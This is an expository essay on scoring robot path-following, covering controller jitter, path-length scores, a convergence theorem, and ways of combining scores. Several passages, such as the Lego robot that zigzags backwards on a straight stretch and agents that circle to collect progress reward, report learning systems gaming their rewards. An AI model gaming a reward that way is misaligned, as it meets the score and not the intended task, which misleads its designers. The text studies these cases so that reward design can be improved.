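Most of these researchers don't consider the score the main cause. Xie and colleagues point to exploration noise, the random variation that reinforcement learning adds to a controller's commands during training so that it can discover better ones. They say some of the resulting jerky sequences earn high rewards, and the network learns to reproduce them.

Jiang and colleagues and Ahn and colleagues switched off the random variation before they measured the commands, so the jitter they found is part of what the network learned, not leftover randomness. Exploration noise could still have shaped that learning, but none of these studies varied it while keeping the score the same.

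Sensor noise also contributes to the oscillation. Ahn and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop and then added noise to its readings. With plain PPO, its smoothness score (higher is less smooth) rose from 1.16 with perfect readings to 1.94 at the highest noise level. The noise made the oscillation considerably worse, but more than half of the oscillation was present without it.

Delay alone can cause oscillation. If a follower is 1 m from a stationary target and corrects its whole error at every step, using a reading that is one step old, its positions relative to the target will be 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 m, and this cycle will repeat forever. With an up-to-date reading, the same rule would put it on the target in one step. If it corrects only a quarter of the error each time, it settles down despite the delay. Delay may well explain some of the trouble on real robots, but it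 is a poor explanation for the difference between Jiang and colleagues' controllers, which controlled the same simulated robot.

*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) attributes jitter to a network that responds too strongly to tiny changes in its input. The paper's method, ASAP, trains the network to predict its next command from the previous state and penalises commands that differ from the prediction. It also includes a version of the Grad-CAPS penalty. In a simulated reaching task, ASAP reduced oscillation by 31 percent, and the arm's average distance from its target fell from 0.90 to 0.62 cm.

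This result is evidence against the idea that the score rewarded the oscillation. If oscillating had helped the arm stay close to its target, suppressing it should have increased the error. Xie and colleagues found something similar when they added a heavy penalty on command changes to the reward. The character learned more slowly but ended up copying the walk and the footwork drill more accurately. However, it failed to learn the backflip at all.

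Xie and colleagues' results also show that changing the reward can work about as well as changing the network's loss. Adding a moderate penalty on command changes to the reward reduced the fast part of the backflip commands from 26.6 to 2.8 percent, with the same type of network and the same exploration noise. The Jacobian penalty reduced it to 4.0 percent without changing the reward. An oversensitive network may cause the jitter, but penalizing jitter in the reward also makes the network less sensitive.

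The robot arm without a neural network also had no exploration noise in its motor commands, yet it chattered under two of the error-only scores. Neither an oversensitive network nor exploration noise can therefore explain every case.

Most plausibly, noise, delay and oversensitive networks create the oscillation, and a tracking score does little to remove it. This fits the small penalty for weaving calculated in the previous section. If so, the jitter is at most a mild form of specification gaming, because the controller gained little or nothing from it in most of these cases. The scoring did contribute, since Jiang and colleagues got far more jitter when they removed the penalties.

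### A Lego robot that zigzagged backwards

In an older case, zigzagging did earn reward. Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learning algorithm called Sarsa on board a small Lego robot and gave it two tasks, with different results. Later retellings describe a path-following task that rewarded the robot for staying on a marked path. None of the robot's three actions let it stand still, so it seemed that it would have to drive along the path to keep earning reward.

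The robot had no reverse action, but it could zigzag slowly backwards by alternating two of its actions. This let it drive back and forth along the first straight stretch without ever having to take a bend. The remedy was an extra reward for choosing to move forward. Rewarding progress along the path would have been more direct, but the robot's sensors were too limited to locate it on the path.

This robot was doing what its reward favoured, unlike the jittering humanoid. The reward, like any nearest-point score, was the same on every part of the path. The straight stretch was the safest part, and the robot could stay there only by zigzagging. A length score would not have reliably fixed this, because a robot can cover exactly the right distance by going back and forth.

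## Why does matching path length alone admit unrelated trajectories?

Path length is the sum of the sizes of a follower's steps, regardless of direction, so the Lego robot could have covered the right distance by going back and forth. Describing 100 steps across flat ground takes 200 numbers, a size and a direction for each step. Matching path length only requires the 100 sizes to add up to the right total.

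Any change that keeps the step sizes therefore keeps the score. A designer could move the whole path to another city, rotate it, mirror it, run it backwards or shuffle its steps, and the length ratio would stay the same. Suppose again that the target moves in a straight line for 100 m at 1 m/s. The followers below all start at the same point as the target, and all except the last move at 1 m/s:

| Follower | Length ratio | Mean error |
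|---|---|---|
| Straight line, opposite direction | 1 | 100 m |
| Straight line, at right angles | 1 | 71 m |
| One lap of a circle, setting off with the target | 1 | 55 m |
| Rocking in place, 1,000 strokes of 10 cm | 1 | 50 m |
| Standing still | 0 | 50 m |

Rocking in place is no better than standing still for keeping up with the target, but it gets a perfect length score.

The score doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones either. A straight path that leaves at an angle $\theta$ to the target's path has a mean error of $100\sin(\theta/2)$ metres, which is about 4 m at 5 degrees and 100 m at 180 degrees. The length ratio is exactly 1 at every angle. The mean error also grows with the length of the run, whereas the 10 cm zigzag had a mean error of 5 cm however far the target went.

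### Matching the distance second by second

A stricter score would compare the distance covered in each second, not just the total. This would penalize a follower that covers 100 m in 20 seconds and then stops. The four moving followers in the table would still pass, because they match the target's speed at every moment. The stricter score fixes 100 of the robot's 200 choices, the step sizes, but leaves the 100 directions free.

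Some US insurers record customers' speeds and say that this preserves privacy because the records don't include location. In *Transforming Speed Sequences into Road Rays on the Map with Elastic Pathing*, Gao, Firner and colleagues (2017) tried to work out drivers' routes from the speed record, the starting point and a road map. Even within one mile of a grocery store, they counted over 100,000 possible routes.

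Their algorithm looks for a route on which the car's behaviour makes sense. If the car stopped, there should be an intersection at that distance, and if it turned, it should have been going slowly enough. When the record and the map disagree slightly, the algorithm stretches or compresses the distance to make them fit, and picks the route that needs the least adjustment. It placed the destination within 500 m for 24 percent of 254 trips in New Jersey and 27.5 percent of 691 trips in Seattle.

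Gao and colleagues reasonably call this a substantial breach of privacy, since many people would object to an insurer locating a quarter of their trips. But the result is poor for tracking, because about three quarters of the estimated destinations were more than 500 m off, even though the algorithm knew the starting point and could rule out any route that left the road. A drone over open ground has no roads or intersections to narrow the possibilities, and it may not need to slow down for a turn.

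### Why a learner gets no pull towards the target

A score can be useful for training even if it is imperfect, provided that improving it usually moves the follower towards the intended behaviour. Path length doesn't do this. Suppose a learner minimises the squared difference between its path length $L$ and the reference length. To see how it would adjust its path, we need to know how $L$ changes when one of its positions $p_t$ moves slightly. For any position except the first and last,

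$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_t} = u_{t-1} - u_t$$

where $u_{t-1}$ is the direction of the step arriving at $p_t$ and $u_t$ is the direction of the step leaving it, both written as vectors of length 1. If the path is too long, the learner cuts its corners. If the path is too short, it makes them sharper. On a straight stretch the two directions cancel, so only the ends of the path can usefully move.

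The target's position doesn't appear in this formula. The reference affects the adjustment only through its total length, which determines whether the learner should travel more or less, so improving the score can make the tracking worse. Suppose a follower goes 90 m in the opposite direction at a steady speed. Its mean error is 95 m. Its path is 10 m shorter than the reference, and the only adjustment that improves its score is to go farther the same way. At 100 m its length score is perfect, but its mean error has risen to 100 m.

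Once the lengths match, the learner can't improve its score, so it will tend to keep the first matching path it found, which is likely to be a simple one. The runaway agent, for example, would score perfectly on length for every possible route in Inden and Jost's task. A network could probably produce that agent's path using only the constant input, without encoding any turns.

### Creatures that learned to run before they could steer

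Engineers sometimes reward robots for moving, regardless of where they go. *On the Generalization Capability of Evolved Counter-propagation Neuro-controllers for Robot Navigation* (2020) uses one score for fast, straight driving that avoids obstacles and another for reaching targets. It counts only the target-reaching task as navigation because the other has no destination.

In *Evolution of Sustained Foraging in 3D Environments With Physics*, Chaumont and Adami (2011) combined the two kinds of reward. They evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, each with a neural network that sensed the distance and direction to a piece of food, usually 10 m away. At first, the fitness function rewarded only progress towards the food. If $\Delta_t$ is how much closer the creature got at step $t$, its fitness was the product of $(1+\Delta_t)$ over all steps.

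This didn't work, because the best creatures hardly moved. Chaumont and Adami concluded that early generations got too little reward for locomotion, so they multiplied fitness by a second term, 100 times the distance between the creature's first and last positions. Evolution then quickly produced fast movers that were poor at following targets. Chaumont and Adami suggest that a faster gait is easier to evolve than better steering.

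Their other results support this. Forward movement appeared reliably within 20 generations, but after 40 generations only 3 percent of 400 runs had produced creatures that took at least two different paths when the food was in different places. The distance term also rewards a creature that never steers. If the food is in front in one trial and behind in another, a creature that always walks forward loses about as much progress in one as it gains in the other, but it is rewarded for distance in both.

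To fix this, they capped the rewarded distance at 1 m. A creature still had to learn to move, but beyond the first metre it could raise its fitness only by approaching food. Past the cap, the distance term is constant, much as a length score is the same for every path of the matching length. This helps here because the food term still guides the creature, whereas a follower scored only on length has no other term to guide it.

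After several more stages of evolution with different rewards, the best creatures reached their first piece of food in over 90 percent of trials and rarely missed the later ones. But one of the earlier creatures handled some food positions badly, and in those cases it seemed to move in the same arbitrary direction wherever the food was. Chaumont and Adami suspect it was falling back on the blind forward gait that its ancestors had evolved for the distance reward.

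They don't report how many runs went wrong before the cap, so this is an account of a design problem rather than a controlled comparison. The term also measured the straight-line distance from start to finish, which is stricter than path length, so rocking in place or walking in a full circle would have earned almost nothing. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a common loophole under other rewards, in which an agent circles repeatedly, collecting a reward for progress each time, and never reaches its goal.

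### The measured length may be wrong

These examples assume the evaluator knows the true path length. A measured length also depends on how often the evaluator records positions and how accurate the readings are.

Infrequent readings could hide the zigzag because they cut corners. If a logger records the 100 m circle every 25 seconds, the recorded path is a square with a perimeter of 90 m. With a reading every 50 seconds, it is a 64 m trip across the circle and back. The target's straight path measures 100 m at either interval. *Scale-insensitive estimation of speed and distance traveled from animal tracking data* points out that, all else being equal, this bias is greater for animals that take more winding paths. In a tracking score, infrequent readings therefore omit the most distance for the followers that wander the most.

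Noise has the opposite effect, and Ranacher and colleagues give a formula for the excess. If the true distance between two points is $d$ and each reading has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the two directions, then

$$\text{excess} = \sqrt{d^2 + 4\sigma^2 - C} - d$$

where $C$ measures how similar the two errors are. It is zero if they are unrelated and $4\sigma^2$ if they are identical. With unrelated errors of 3 m, a 5 m step comes out about 2.8 m too long and a 10 m step about 1.7 m too long. (The formula uses the root-mean-square distance. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the ordinary average for the 5 m step is about 2 m too long.)

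GPS errors a few seconds apart are usually similar, so real measurements can be much more accurate than this. In the researchers' walking test, according to Motherboard, a technology news site, distances of 1 m and 5 m measured 1.2 m and 5.6 m on average. The absolute excess grew with distance, contrary to what the formula predicts for a fixed $C$, because errors at points farther apart were less similar. By contrast, *Recording fine‐scale movement of ground beetles by two methods* found an error of nearly 2 m that did not grow with the distance covered.

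GPS also overestimates distance by different amounts in different surroundings. *Quantifying distance overestimation from global positioning system in urban spaces* (2016) reports a median overestimate of 14 percent among low buildings and 97 percent among high ones. If a robot perfectly followed a planned route of known length between tall buildings, the ratio of measured path length to planned length could be nearly 2. Evaluators therefore can't correct every measurement by the same percentage.

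Osinga, de Knegt and colleagues (2026), in *Camera traps and GPS telemetry can provide similar estimates of daily travel*, show both biases in the same data. They simulated animals that travelled about 16 km a day and sampled their positions with realistic GPS noise. Adding up the straight lines between positions overestimated the distance when readings were two minutes or less apart, and underestimated it when they were five minutes or more apart. With readings two hours or more apart, the total was less than half the true distance.

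The biases must cancel at some interval between two and five minutes between readings, but that interval would be different for another animal or receiver. Osinga and colleagues got more stable results by fitting a statistical model of continuous movement that accounts for GPS error. The model's average estimates were generally within 10 percent of the truth for readings up to an hour apart.

The researchers also compared methods on real red deer and wild boar, whose true travel distances nobody knows. The straight-line totals were 3.6 to 5.2 km a day lower than estimates from camera traps, which measure an animal's speed as it passes.

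Noise would make a perfect follower's measured path too long, so a follower trained on measured length could improve its score by travelling less than the target. In the extreme case, it needn't move at all. With unrelated errors of 3 m, a parked robot would appear to jump more than 5 m between readings and would record the full 100 m after about 20 readings. This would take longer with a typical GPS receiver, whose successive errors are more alike, but the recorded distance would still keep growing while the robot stood still.

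## Why do position and length together pin down the path?

Many different followers can meet a limit on either score alone. On the same straight 100 m path, with the target moving at 1 m/s, a follower can travel any distance in narrow zigzags, even 200 m, and still meet a 5 cm limit on mean error. A follower that leaves at right angles can meet a 1 percent limit on excess length. Followers that meet both limits stay near the target and travel in roughly its direction for most of the way, although neither score measures direction.

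### The theorem

If a series of followers has mean errors that shrink to zero and path lengths that approach the reference length, the followers' directions of travel also approach the target's.

Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the follower's direction and the target's direction at the same moment. The quantity $1-\cos\varphi$ is 0 when the two directions agree, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. The theorem is that the average of this quantity over the distance the follower travels shrinks to zero.

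Mathematicians call this combination of conditions strict convergence. *A square root velocity framework for curves of bounded variation* (Grasmair, 2022) uses it to compare shapes. Curves of bounded variation have finite length and may have jumps. A sequence of them converges strictly if their average distance to the limiting curve goes to zero and their lengths approach its length.

Without the condition on length, the staircase paradox returns. *The relaxed area of S^1-valued singular maps in the strict BV-convergence* (2023) gives an example in which functions tend to zero while their total variation, the one-dimensional version of path length, stays at 4. *On length measures of planar closed curves* assumes that the directions converge, whereas here their convergence follows from the condition on a single number, the total length.

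### A proof with numbers in it

Suppose the follower stays within $\varepsilon$ of the target, and let $\ell$ and $L$ be the lengths of the follower's and target's paths. When the follower moves a short distance at an angle $\varphi$ to the target's direction, only a fraction $\cos\varphi$ of that distance is progress in that direction. The remaining fraction, $1-\cos\varphi$, is wasted, so the total waste is $\ell$ minus the total progress.

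The total progress can't be much less than $L$. If the target moves in a straight line, the follower's progress falls short by at most $2\varepsilon$, one $\varepsilon$ for each end of the run. Each turn can cost a little more, because the direction in which we measure progress changes while the follower is slightly out of place. That costs at most $\varepsilon$ times the angle of the turn in radians. With $\Theta$ for the sum of all the target's turns, counting left and right turns as positive,

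$$\text{average of } (1-\cos\varphi) \;\le\; \frac{\ell - L + (2+\Theta)\,\varepsilon}{\ell}$$

As the positional error shrinks and the lengths come to match, the term with $\varepsilon$ and the difference $\ell-L$ both go to zero, so the directions have to agree. For the 45-degree zigzag, $\ell-L$ stays at 41.4 m however narrow the zigzag becomes, so the limit on the heading error does not shrink to zero.

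The inequality is also useful when neither score is perfect. Suppose the target drives one lap of a circle with a 100 m circumference, so $\Theta = 2\pi$, and the follower stays within 10 cm of it and travels 101 m. The average of $1-\cos\varphi$ is then at most 0.018. If the follower's heading error were constant, it would be at most about 11 degrees.

Warner (2023), in *Curves and Length*, proves a related inequality. Mark some checkpoints on a curve and join them with straight lines. The squared difference between the curve's direction and the lines' directions, added up along the curve, is at most twice the amount by which the curve is longer than the lines. (In the exact version, the vectors that stand for the lines' directions are slightly shorter than 1 wherever the curve bends.)

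Warner later shows that totals measured along a path also converge if the curves converge in both position and length, and the amount added per metre depends continuously on the location and direction of travel. For example, a drone might use more energy per metre when it heads into the wind. A follower with nearly perfect scores on both measures would then use nearly the same amount of energy as a perfect follower, even though neither score measures wind.

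### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about direction and doesn't guarantee the right speed at each moment. A follower could switch between 2 m/s and a standstill every twentieth of a second. It would stay within 5 cm of the target, travel the right distance and always face the right way, but never move at the right speed.

If every follower moves at a constant speed, the velocities converge as well. The standard argument starts from the fact that the followers' average velocity over any fixed stretch of time approaches the target's, because their positions do. This is called weak convergence, and it holds even for ever-narrower zigzags, whose sideways movements cancel out. Write $v$ for the follower's velocity and $w$ for the target's, and expand the square:

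$$\text{average of } |v-w|^2 = \text{average of } |v|^2 - 2\,(\text{average of } v\cdot w) + \text{average of } |w|^2$$

The target's speed is 1 m/s, so the last term is 1, and the middle term approaches −2 by weak convergence. If the follower's path length also approaches the target's, its constant speed approaches 1 m/s, so the first term approaches 1 and the total approaches zero. For the 45-degree zigzag, the first term is 2, so the total stays at 1, the square of the zigzag's sideways speed. The general rule, called the Radon–Riesz property, is that weak convergence plus convergence of size gives ordinary convergence.

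Warner proves that any continuous path of finite length can be re-timed to run at a constant speed, so this assumption doesn't limit the shape of the path. But re-timing removes the stops and starts.

An evaluator who cares about them could instead measure the length of a function's graph, which has the input variable as an extra axis. Huguet (2026) works with this length in *Relaxation of one-dimensional variational problems without growth constraints*. With time on that axis, and one second drawn as long as one metre, the stop-and-go follower's graph is 14 percent longer than the target's.

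How distance is measured also matters. *Explicit formulas of strict BV relaxed energies for polyconvex functionals* (2026) gives a general convergence theorem, due to Reshetnyak, which requires that two moves combine into one shorter than the sum of their lengths unless both point the same way. Ordinary straight-line distance meets this condition.

Position and length do not pin down the path if length is measured in taxicab distance, which adds the horizontal and vertical movements separately. In Huguet's example, a jump of 1 to the right and a jump of 1 upwards move closer together until they merge into one diagonal jump. The taxicab length is 2 before and after the merger, so it doesn't reflect the change of direction. The ordinary length drops from 2 to 1.414. An engineer who added up the readings of a machine's two motors would be measuring taxicab distance by mistake, and a staircase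 would get a perfect length ratio against a diagonal.

Finally, the inequality uses the follower's largest distance from the target, whereas the positional score is usually a mean, which a brief excursion may barely change. If an otherwise perfect follower dashes 5 m sideways and back in half a second, its mean error over the 100-second run rises by only 1.25 cm, but its path grows by about 9.5 m. The length score therefore helps to limit the worst error as well as the direction. *The relaxed area of S^1-valued singular maps* includes the corresponding theorem that, in one dimension and under certain conditions, strict convergence forces the largest error to zero.

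### What one percent of extra length allows

The inequality becomes an exact formula when the reference is straight and the follower starts and finishes exactly where the target does. If the follower's path is longer by a fraction $e$, it travels $(1+e)L$ and makes $L$ of progress, so

$$\text{average of } \cos\varphi = \frac{1}{1+e} \qquad\qquad \text{average of } (1-\cos\varphi) = \frac{e}{1+e}$$

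With 1 percent of extra length, the average of $1-\cos\varphi$ is 0.0099, which corresponds to a typical heading error of about 8 degrees. The error may be spread unevenly. For example, the follower could drive perfectly except for once reversing half a metre, which it then has to cover again. But at most about 7 percent of its path can be more than 30 degrees off course.

Biologists use the ratio of net displacement to path length as a straightness index. *Physical crowding truncates intrinsic Lévy-like motility into caste-specific movement regimes*, a study of termites, calculates it over five-second windows that move forward one second at a time. Short windows would also suit evaluating a tracker against a gently curving reference path, since the path would be almost straight within each window.

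Limiting the extra length does much less to limit how far the follower strays sideways. The points it can visit form an ellipse with the start and finish as its foci. Joo, Etienne and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for describing dyadic movement*, describe a measure that uses such ellipses to work out where two animals could have met between recorded positions, given a maximum speed. On a straight path of length $L$, the ellipse extends sideways by

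$$\frac{L}{2}\sqrt{2e+e^2}$$

For a 100 m path, the two limits are:

| Extra length | Typical heading error | Largest possible sideways deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (1 cm) | 0.8° | 0.7 m |
| 0.1% (10 cm) | 2.6° | 2.2 m |
| 1% (1 m) | 8.1° | 7.1 m |
| 10% (10 m) | 24.6° | 22.9 m |
| 41.4% (41.4 m) | 45° | 50 m |

*The Effects of Inaccurate Data*, a set of worked exercises, includes a railway version of the case in the table's first row. A rail 1 cm too long for a 100 m gap bends into an arc that rises 61 cm in the middle. The limit in the table is slightly higher because two straight lines that meet in the middle rise farther than an arc of the same total length.

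The deviation depends on the square root of the extra length, so halving it means cutting the extra length to a quarter. To keep a follower within 10 cm of the line by its length alone, an evaluator would have to limit the extra length to 0.2 mm in 100 m, which is too fine for any of the measurements described so far. The positional score detects such deviations easily. A follower that uses its 1 percent of extra length on a single 7 m detour, while keeping level with the target, has a mean error of about 3.5 m.

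The positional score is also needed to fix the endpoints. Without it, a follower could drive 100 m in the wrong direction, with a heading error of 180 degrees throughout, and add no extra length. For a 101 m path, the typical heading error is 8.1 degrees when the endpoints match exactly, and at most 8.8 degrees when the follower only has to be within 10 cm of the target at the start and finish. With the same tolerance, the typical error can be as high as 3.6 degrees even if the length ratio is exactly 1.

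### Scoring direction directly

An evaluator could measure direction instead of relying on length. Joo and colleagues reviewed twelve measures of how pairs of individuals move together and found that some were better at detecting proximity and others at detecting coordination in direction or speed. One of the coordination measures is the average cosine of the difference in heading, which is the quantity above averaged over readings instead of distance travelled.

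This score would detect the 45-degree zigzag, but two animals walking in parallel a kilometre apart would get a perfect 1. Grasmair's shape distance, which combines the two lengths with the cosine of the angle between the directions, has the same weakness because it treats a curve and a shifted copy of it as identical. Both measures should be paired with a positional score, just as path length is.

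Length has a practical advantage, because it needs only two totals. A heading score needs both directions at every moment, on clocks that agree.

### Only extra length needs a penalty

The checkpoint argument already ruled out a path that stays close to the target but is much too short. The inequality gives a similar bound without checkpoints, because the average of $1-\cos\varphi$ is never negative:

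$$\ell \;\ge\; L - (2+\Theta)\,\varepsilon$$

A follower that stays within 10 cm of the 100 m circle has to travel at least 99.2 m. Huguet proves a general version for graph length, showing that convergence is strict if the functions converge on average and their lengths do not exceed the limit's length in the long run. There is therefore no need to require separately that the lengths not be too short.

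The follower also can't make up for a zigzag on one stretch by travelling much less on another. On the straight path, a follower that stays within 10 cm of the target has to travel at least 49.8 m in the first half, so if its total is 100 m, it can travel at most 50.2 m in the second.

A designer could therefore penalise only the part of the length ratio above 1. Daum and colleagues' drift error also penalises short paths. This makes little difference for a follower that is already close, but it matters more early in training. If only extra length were penalised, only the positional score would penalise a parked follower for staying still.

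A winding reference is the other exception. The follower that drives straight down the middle of the target's 10 cm zigzag has no extra length, yet its heading is always 45 degrees off. The inequality allows this because the target makes about 500 right-angled turns, or 785 radians in total. With that much turning, the follower's path can be up to 79 m shorter than the target's at a tolerance of 10 cm, and up to 79 cm shorter at 1 mm. The more the reference turns, the tighter the tolerance needs to be.

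### Four followers on both scores

The table gives both scores for four followers on the straight 100 m path. A follower passes on position if its mean error is at most 10 cm, and on length if its ratio is between 0.95 and 1.05. The accurate follower runs parallel to the target, 2 cm to one side. The zigzagging one weaves at 45 degrees and turns back at 10 cm. The unrelated one leaves at right angles at 1 m/s, and the lagging one waits two seconds before following the target's path at the same speed.

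| Follower | Mean error | Length ratio | Position | Length | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2 cm | 1.00 | pass | pass | pass |
| Zigzagging | 5 cm | 1.41 | pass | fail | fail |
| Unrelated, equal length | 71 m | 1.00 | fail | pass | fail |
| Lagging | 1.98 m | 0.98 | fail | pass | fail |

The lagging follower fails only because the positional score compares positions at the same moment. If the score instead used the distance to the nearest point on the target's path, the follower's error would be zero and it would pass both tests. That may be the right result for a delivery robot, since a two-second delay hardly matters, but a camera drone two seconds behind a fast cyclist could lose the shot.

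## How should the two scores be combined, and what still gets past them?

Setting a pass mark for each score can reject a bad follower, but training usually needs a single number that ranks imperfect ones. Any sensible way of combining the scores puts a perfect follower first, but different methods rank imperfect followers differently.

This example compares three followers on the straight 100 m path. The position score is 1 minus the mean error in metres, and the length score is 1 minus the gap between the length ratio and 1. Neither score can go below 0. The zigzagging and unrelated followers are the same as before. The third, the unsteady follower, has a poor sensor. It heads the right way, but its mean error is 30 cm and it travels 130 m.

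| Follower | Position | Length | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzagging | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsteady | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The zigzag wins under the average and the product, and the unsteady follower wins under the minimum. The minimum isn't obviously the right choice. The unsteady follower travels 11 m less than the zigzag, but its positional error is six times as large, so someone who mostly cares about staying close would choose the zigzag.

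### What each rule lets an optimiser trade

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The average is a weighted sum with equal weights, so 1 cm of mean error counts as much as 1 m of extra travel, because each lowers its score by 0.01. The zigzag travels 11 m farther than the unsteady follower but stays 25 cm closer to the target, so it gets the higher average.

The unrelated follower averages 0.5 even though it finishes 141 m from the target, because its position score stops at 0. Without that floor, its position score would be about −70, and the length score would barely offset it. Real trackers can have a similar floor. *MimicAll* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to copy movements, uses an exponential curve to turn each error in position, orientation and velocity into a score, then adds up the weighted scores. Once an error is large, its score is close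 to zero, and straying farther barely lowers it.

When the two scores are multiplied, the benefit of raising one depends on the value of the other. For the zigzag, raising the length score by 0.01 adds 0.0095 to the product, while raising the position score by 0.01 adds only 0.0059, so an optimiser gains more by improving the weaker score. A zero on either measure makes the product zero, which eliminates the unrelated follower. But a strong score can still make up for a mediocre one.

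The minimum allows no such compensation because only the lower score counts. But improving the higher score then has no effect, so the unsteady follower could eliminate its positional error and still score 0.7. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems Using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2024) uses the equivalent rule for costs, which is to take the largest weighted cost. It adds a small multiple of the sum of the costs as a tie-break, so reducing the other costs still helps slightly.

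The minimum also depends on how errors are converted to scores, so the designer still has to decide how bad an error of a given size is. If the position score reached 0 at 50 cm instead of 1 m, the zigzag would score 0.90 on position and the unsteady follower 0.40, and the zigzag would win under the minimum too.

### Followers that no weights can select

A designer who prefers the unsteady follower can put it first by changing the weights in the sum, but only if the weight on position is between 0.30 and about 0.31. Above that range the zigzag wins, and below it the unrelated follower does. If the unsteady follower scored 0.65 on both measures instead of 0.70, no weights would put it first.

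It would still be a reasonable choice, because neither of the others beats it on both scores. Such a follower is Pareto-optimal, meaning no available alternative is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of all such followers.

A weighted sum can miss some of the followers on the front. If each follower is plotted as a point, with its position score on one axis and its length score on the other, the weights set the slope of a straight line. The winner is the first point the line touches as it slides in from the top right corner. If the front has a dent in it, which makes it non-convex, the line never touches the points inside the dent first, whatever its slope.

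Wilde and colleagues show this with a robot that has to take a short path past two obstacles while keeping its distance from them. The weighted sum finds only a few of the Pareto-optimal paths, however finely the weights are adjusted, while the weighted maximum can find all of them. Using the maximum makes planning on a graph much harder in the worst case, but on a map with 2,000 points their algorithm found nearly optimal paths in under three seconds.

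A weighted sum can reach every trade-off if the costs are continuous and convex. Convexity means that the cost of a path halfway between two others is no higher than the average of their costs.

Mean error and path length are both convex if the follower can move freely, but a length score that also penalises short paths is not. Suppose one follower goes 100 m with the target and another goes 100 m the opposite way. Both have perfect length scores, but the path halfway between them stays at the start and is penalised for being too short. Penalising only extra length keeps the score convex. The floor under the position score also breaks convexity, and so can the limits of the vehicle. For example, the path halfway between two mirror-image zigzags is a straight line at a slower speed, which a drone with a fixed airspeed can't fly.

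A rule that can reach every trade-off in theory may not do so in training. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested reinforcement learning on a game in which a submarine looks for treasure. More distant treasure scores higher, but each step subtracts a point. The game has ten Pareto-optimal solutions on a non-convex front. With 11 settings of the weights, the weighted sum found only the two extremes, and the weighted maximum found three solutions. An algorithm that learns many trade-offs at once, without combining the objectives into one number, found nine. In a second game, with three objectives, the weighted sum found more solutions than the weighted maximum.

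Other results are similarly mixed. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) finds that a smoothed version of the weighted maximum handles non-convex fronts better than a weighted sum, but still has trouble when the front also has breaks. According to *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a product-like rule from bargaining theory could in principle reach solutions that a weighted sum misses. The paper also describes practical failures of nonlinear rules, including training signals too variable for the algorithm to control.

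### Hard limits

A hard limit rejects any follower that crosses it, however good its other scores are. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Exploring Motor Skills with Spacetime Bounds*, trained a simulated human character almost entirely with such limits. Its centre of mass had to stay within 20 cm of the reference in each direction, its joints within about 40 degrees, and its hands and feet within 50 cm. The character earned 1 point for each step inside these limits, and the attempt ended as soon as it crossed one.

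For six of eight movements, this needed less training than DeepMimic, a well-known method that rewards close tracking. Walking took 4 million samples instead of 24 million, but a jump and a backflip took more than they did with DeepMimic. The limits also kept the character from skipping hard parts. In a break dance with two full turns in the air, the character trained with hard limits reproduced the turns, but the one trained only on a tracking reward didn't. Ma and colleagues explain that a tracking reward can favour skipping a risky move, because a character that goes longer without falling collects more reward in total.

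They also tried a weighted average of a tracking score and a style score, for example to produce a cartwheel that uses less energy. Of 16 combinations of movement, style and weight, seven failed outright, five produced no new style and two were unstable. When they added the hard limits to the same kind of average, training succeeded at every weight they tried, though the styles were slightly weaker than when they used only the limits and the style score. The limits worked as a gate, a component that multiplies the rest of the score, so doing well elsewhere can't make up for failing it.

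But every path inside the limits earns the same reward. If a designer rewarded a follower only for staying within 10 cm of its target, the 10 cm zigzag would score as well as exact following, and even the small penalty for weaving would disappear. Tighter limits leave less room for weaving, but training on the cartwheel failed when the limits were too tight.

Choosing limits can be easier than choosing weights. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) specifies a robot's task entirely through constraints, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights among them. The robot can still violate those constraints. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) points out that no method yet guarantees near-zero violations, especially during learning. This matters if the robot is learning in the real world and a fall could break it.

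### Keeping the scores separate

An evaluator can also leave the scores separate and keep every follower on the Pareto front. Sheybani, Izquierdo and Roth (2020) did this in *Evolving Dyadic Strategies for a Cooperative Physical Task*, with pairs of simulated agents that pushed an egg along a moving path from opposite sides. They dropped the egg if either agent pushed too gently and crushed it if both pushed too hard. The pairs had five objectives: tracking error, force outside the safe range, each agent's effort, and the jerkiness of the forces.

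The algorithm evolved five populations of 500 pairs for 100 generations and produced many different strategies. In one pair, both agents concentrated on tracking, so they followed the path accurately but consistently broke the force limits. In another, both concentrated on holding the egg safely and failed to follow the path.

A Pareto front keeps specialists like these, and in the earlier example it would keep the unrelated follower, because no other follower beats its length score. Sheybani and colleagues therefore discarded pairs that tracked worse than if they had done nothing, and pairs whose force penalty was as bad as breaking the egg at every step. That left 32,772 pairs. To examine the best strategies more closely, they set stricter limits on tracking and force, which 7,359 pairs met. They still had to decide what was good enough, but they could do so after seeing the options.

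### Path length in two robot fitness functions

In *Lamarck's Revenge*, Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023) evolved simulated robots that had 40 seconds to visit a series of points. A robot's fitness was the sum of the distances between the points it had reached, plus its progress towards the next one, minus 0.1 times the length of its path.

The length penalty is mild. A robot that drives straight at the next point gains 1 for each metre of progress and loses 0.1 to the penalty, for a net gain of 0.9. A robot that zigzags at 45 degrees loses 0.14, for a net gain of 0.86, which is only about 5 percent less. It could travel almost 10 m for each metre of progress and still have a positive net score. The time limit may discourage zigzagging more than the penalty does, since a robot with a fixed top speed that zigzags at 45 degrees makes 29 percent less progress in 40 seconds.

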